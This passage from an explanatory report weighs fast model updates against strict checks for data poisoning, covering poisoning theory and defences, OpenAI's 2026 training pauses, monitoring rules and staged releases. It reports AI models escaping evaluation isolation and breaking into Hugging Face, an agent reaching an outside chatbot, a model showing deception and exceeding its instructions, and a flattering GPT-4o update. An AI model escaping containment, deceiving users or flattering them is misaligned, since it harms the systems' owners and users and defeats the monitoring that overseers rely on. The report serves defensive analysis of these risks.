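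According to the general theorem, no method of this kind can guarantee that the error shrinks to zero if the attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of all batches, even by a limited amount each time. Nor can such a method guarantee it if the attacker can add random-looking noise that averages zero and whose strength can grow in proportion to the number of batches. A particular attack of either kind may still fail.

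Hu and Duan also found two cases in which a defence can work. In the first, the attacker poisons only a few batches but can change them by any amount. The defence measures how far the weights moved in the last two updates. A clean batch can also move the weights a long way if it repairs earlier damage, so the calculation removes the influence of everything before those two updates. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the program discards both updates, because the score doesn't show which one was poisoned.

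On a weekly schedule, the system therefore loses two weeks of learning with each alarm, and at least some of that learning probably came from honest customers. The guarantee also weakens quickly as attacks become more common. The limit on the error is proportional to the square of the number of poisoned batches divided by the total number of batches, so if the number of poisoned batches doubles, keeping the same limit takes four times as many batches overall.

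In the second case, the attacker can poison every batch, but only with noise of limited strength that averages to zero. The defence adjusts the penalty separately for different directions in the weights, according to how much harm noise could do in each, because discarding suspect updates would mean discarding nearly all of them. This lets the model learn faster under attack than an earlier method that set the penalties without considering an attacker.

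The experiments used two standard collections of small images, each split into 100 batches. The first defence detected all ten of the randomly chosen batches that the researchers poisoned. With a pretrained network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy on that task was also fairly stable without the defence, so a company watching only accuracy might not have noticed the attack.

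The theory covers general damage, not backdoors, and its guarantees apply to linear models. The broadband company can't use it to decide how strong a penalty to set for a language model. But the theory does show that a cautious update rule slows learning from honest customers, even when it needs no extra checking time.

### What strictness has cost OpenAI

OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much strict validation can slow a large developer. In July, models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company responded.

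The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for release for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published the account, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. It says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't give a total figure.

It does give a figure for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being watched. Monitoring runs alongside the work, so a company with enough spare computing power can gain some safety by using more of it rather than taking more time.

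A second pause followed on 20 September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a badly configured network service. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

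On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful for long jobs, so users probably did lose some benefit when OpenAI shelved the model.

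According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said in November that it had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after the July break-in, and that it would stop training or hold back a model if the evidence fell short of its standards. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have deceived its users, stopping it was the intended benefit of the checks. The drawback of strict checks is that they delay or block good updates, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those there were. The pauses were also responses to misbehaving models and weak isolation rather than poisoned data, so we can learn little from them about what the broadband company would lose by holding customers' conversations for a week.

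In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The earlier calculation suggests one reason. A developer bears most of the loss from delay, while much of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. If the developer counted only half of the 500, it would check for 0.9 hours instead of 3.7, and the total loss, including everyone else's, would rise from 7.7 to 8.9.

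Moving quickly also carries risks. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning about 1% of the training data can corrupt a safety classifier that its operators retrain quickly to keep up with new attacks.

### Checks scaled to risk

The most obvious compromise is to check risky updates for longer and let the rest through quickly. Suppose a fifth of the broadband company's updates change the reward or bring in a new data source, and 8% of those are harmful. Only 0.5% of the rest are harmful, so the overall rate is still 2%. Under the formula, the best checking time is then 9.2 hours for the risky updates and zero for the others. The average cost falls from 7.7 to 4.6. In practice, it would still make sense to run an automatic test a few minutes long on every update.

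The saving depends on sorting the updates correctly. If attackers got every harmful update classed as low-risk, the company would catch none of them and still run the long checks on the others. Its cost would be 11.8, higher than with no checks. The company should sort updates by things an attacker can't easily disguise, such as whether engineers changed the reward code, and not by how ordinary the data look. Even honest engineers can misjudge the risk, as happened at OpenAI, where a reward for a playful writing style must have looked harmless before the models started talking about goblins.

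OpenAI's safety requirements already "vary with the level of risk that we see", said Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at or above a certain level of ability use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra model, it extended the monitoring to all tool use and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff could use it.

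In April 2025, OpenAI said it was building automated tests that could keep up with more frequent updates, and that experts would carry out "deep dives" to make sure the tests measured the right things. Those tests concern severe risks, but a GPT-4o update that month shows why the expert checks matter. The update made the model flatter users, and automated tests failed to catch the problem.

This evidence shows that scaling checks to risk is practical, but not that it catches more faults for the same delay. The approach can also leave gaps. Before the July break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and didn't cover every run in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring considerably, which suggests that it now thinks the earlier coverage was too narrow.

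### Delayed admission of new sources

The company can also quarantine suspicious material without delaying the whole update. It might train each week on conversations from established customers and hold those from new accounts for a month before deciding whether to use them. If new accounts supply 5% of the data, only that 5% is delayed.

The benefit of waiting depends on what the company learns in the meantime. If the fraud team finds and closes a fifth of the remaining false accounts each week, 41% are left after four weeks and 7% after twelve. If nobody is investigating, the delay achieves very little, because an attacker can open accounts early and let them age.

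The case for this rests mostly on how it works. It gives the company information that isn't in the data, such as whether an account later failed to pay its bill. That information matters because a steady attack can look exactly like a real change in the data, as Hu and Duan showed.

Their experiments also provide some indirect support for keeping older, trusted material in each round. iCaRL, one of the methods tested, mixes stored clean examples with each new batch. When only a few batches were poisoned, it held up better than a standard penalty method because the clean examples repeatedly corrected the model. When poisoning with noise was frequent, it did worse than the penalty methods, so reusing old examples does not remove the need to keep bad data out.

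Like a cap on new accounts, the delay holds back honest complaints about new products. The company could let employees read those complaints immediately but keep them out of the training data until the month is over.

### Staged release

A staged release, in which a few users get the update first, is better understood as another kind of check, with real users, than as a way to avoid checking. It limits the harm from faults that those users reveal, but for everyone else the wait is as harmful as any other delay. If a tenth of customers get an update immediately and the rest wait five hours, the average wait is 4.5 hours, compared with 5 if everyone waited.

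Trying a model with real users is worthwhile if they find faults that tests miss. The best evidence that they do is OpenAI's report that limited internal use of a model for long tasks exposed failures that its existing tests had missed. The report covers only one model, and the users were OpenAI's own staff, who knew how to recognise and report a problem.

Other staged releases have a different purpose. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got the model first, in September, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before others could use it to attack them. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. These cases show that a large developer can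 stage a release, but they don't measure how much harm staging prevented.

A small group chosen for its security expertise might miss a poisoned update. If the planted fault affected only elderly callers asking about one router, a trial among businesses would not reveal it. The company should choose first users who resemble the people who will use the update later, and include enough people who ask about rare subjects.

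### Fast patches and slower weight updates

The last compromise separates urgent corrections from learning. When a price changes or a fault appears, the company edits a document, changes the assistant's instructions or switches off a feature. It can make and reverse these changes in minutes. Changes to the weights are much harder to inspect and undo, so the company makes them more slowly.

This can greatly reduce the expected cost in the illustrative calculation, because an update is less urgent once patches have dealt with the most pressing problems. If an hour's delay costs 0.25 instead of 1, the best checking time rises from 3.7 hours to 9.2, and the expected cost falls from 7.7 to 3.3. The total cost of the delay also falls, even though the company checks for longer. Patches may also reduce L by limiting the harm while engineers prepare a rollback.

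Patches can take effect faster than a change of model. In the GPT-4o case, new instructions quickly reduced much of the harm, while restoring the previous version took about a day. A pause is an even simpler reversible measure. Under its August rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity that has set off a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes sense when stopping does little harm, because a needless pause is easy to reverse, unlike a successful break-in. The 20 September incident suggests that such a rule can help by speeding up the response to a detected problem, since most of the time before the work stopped came after the monitoring system had detected it.

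Patches work best for facts and clear prohibitions, and much less well for habits such as misjudging what a customer wants. A patch may also hide a fault without removing it, as OpenAI's instruction to Codex did with the goblins. If engineers then postpone the proper repair, the assistant accumulates instructions that may conflict.

An untested patch can also do harm, as the overly broad security rules described earlier did. Even a gate that tested those rules first recovered only part of the lost performance. The broadband company should try each patch on a few dozen ordinary requests before deploying it, which takes minutes, and give it an expiry date. On that date, an engineer has to check whether the latest weight update has fixed the underlying fault or the patch is still needed.
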